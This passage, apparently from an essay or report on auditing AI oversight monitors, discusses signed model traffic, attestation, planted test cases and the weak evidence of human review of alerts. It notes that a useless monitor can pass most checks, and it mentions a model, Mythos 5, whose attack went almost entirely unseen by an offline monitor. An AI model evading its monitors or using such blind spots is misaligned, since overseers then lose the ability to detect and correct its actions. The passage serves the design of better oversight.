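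The signing could be more useful than the prototype for auditing monitors. An agent's software can fail to log an action, but it can't get text from the model without going through the system that runs the model. If that system signs and counts everything, its records could provide the missing total for internal agents. An auditor could sample the signed traffic and ask for the monitor's entry on each item. On the contractor platforms, this check would have found many exchanges with no classifier record. Anthropic would first have to give an outsider access to the count and a reason to believe it, for example by attesting the signing software.

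### Perfect records of a poor monitor

A company with a useless monitor could pass all of these checks except the planted cases. If the approved program marks every action as harmless, the log will still be complete, the chip will still attest that the approved program ran, and a zero-knowledge proof will still confirm that the program produced each verdict.

Planted test cases are the only protection against a monitor that reads everything but misses harm, and they measure recall only on the kinds of harm the auditor thought of. Anthropic's offline monitor, for example, missed nearly all of Mythos 5's attack in a later test. Proof that the monitor had read every word would have been accurate but falsely reassuring. An auditor who tested it the day before with only ordinary hacking attempts might have measured high recall.

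Proving that people acted on the alerts is even harder. A company can have its staff sign their decisions, but a clerk who clears 50 alerts in a minute still produces valid signatures. Zhao points out that an approval recorded under someone's account doesn't show what that person understood or intended.

Outside records also help prove that monitoring took place. In the Halden case, the clerk's signed note that "supplier confirmed by phone" would be weak evidence on its own. The phone company's record would show a four-minute call to the number in the old file, and the bank's record would show that the wholesaler cancelled the transfer afterwards.
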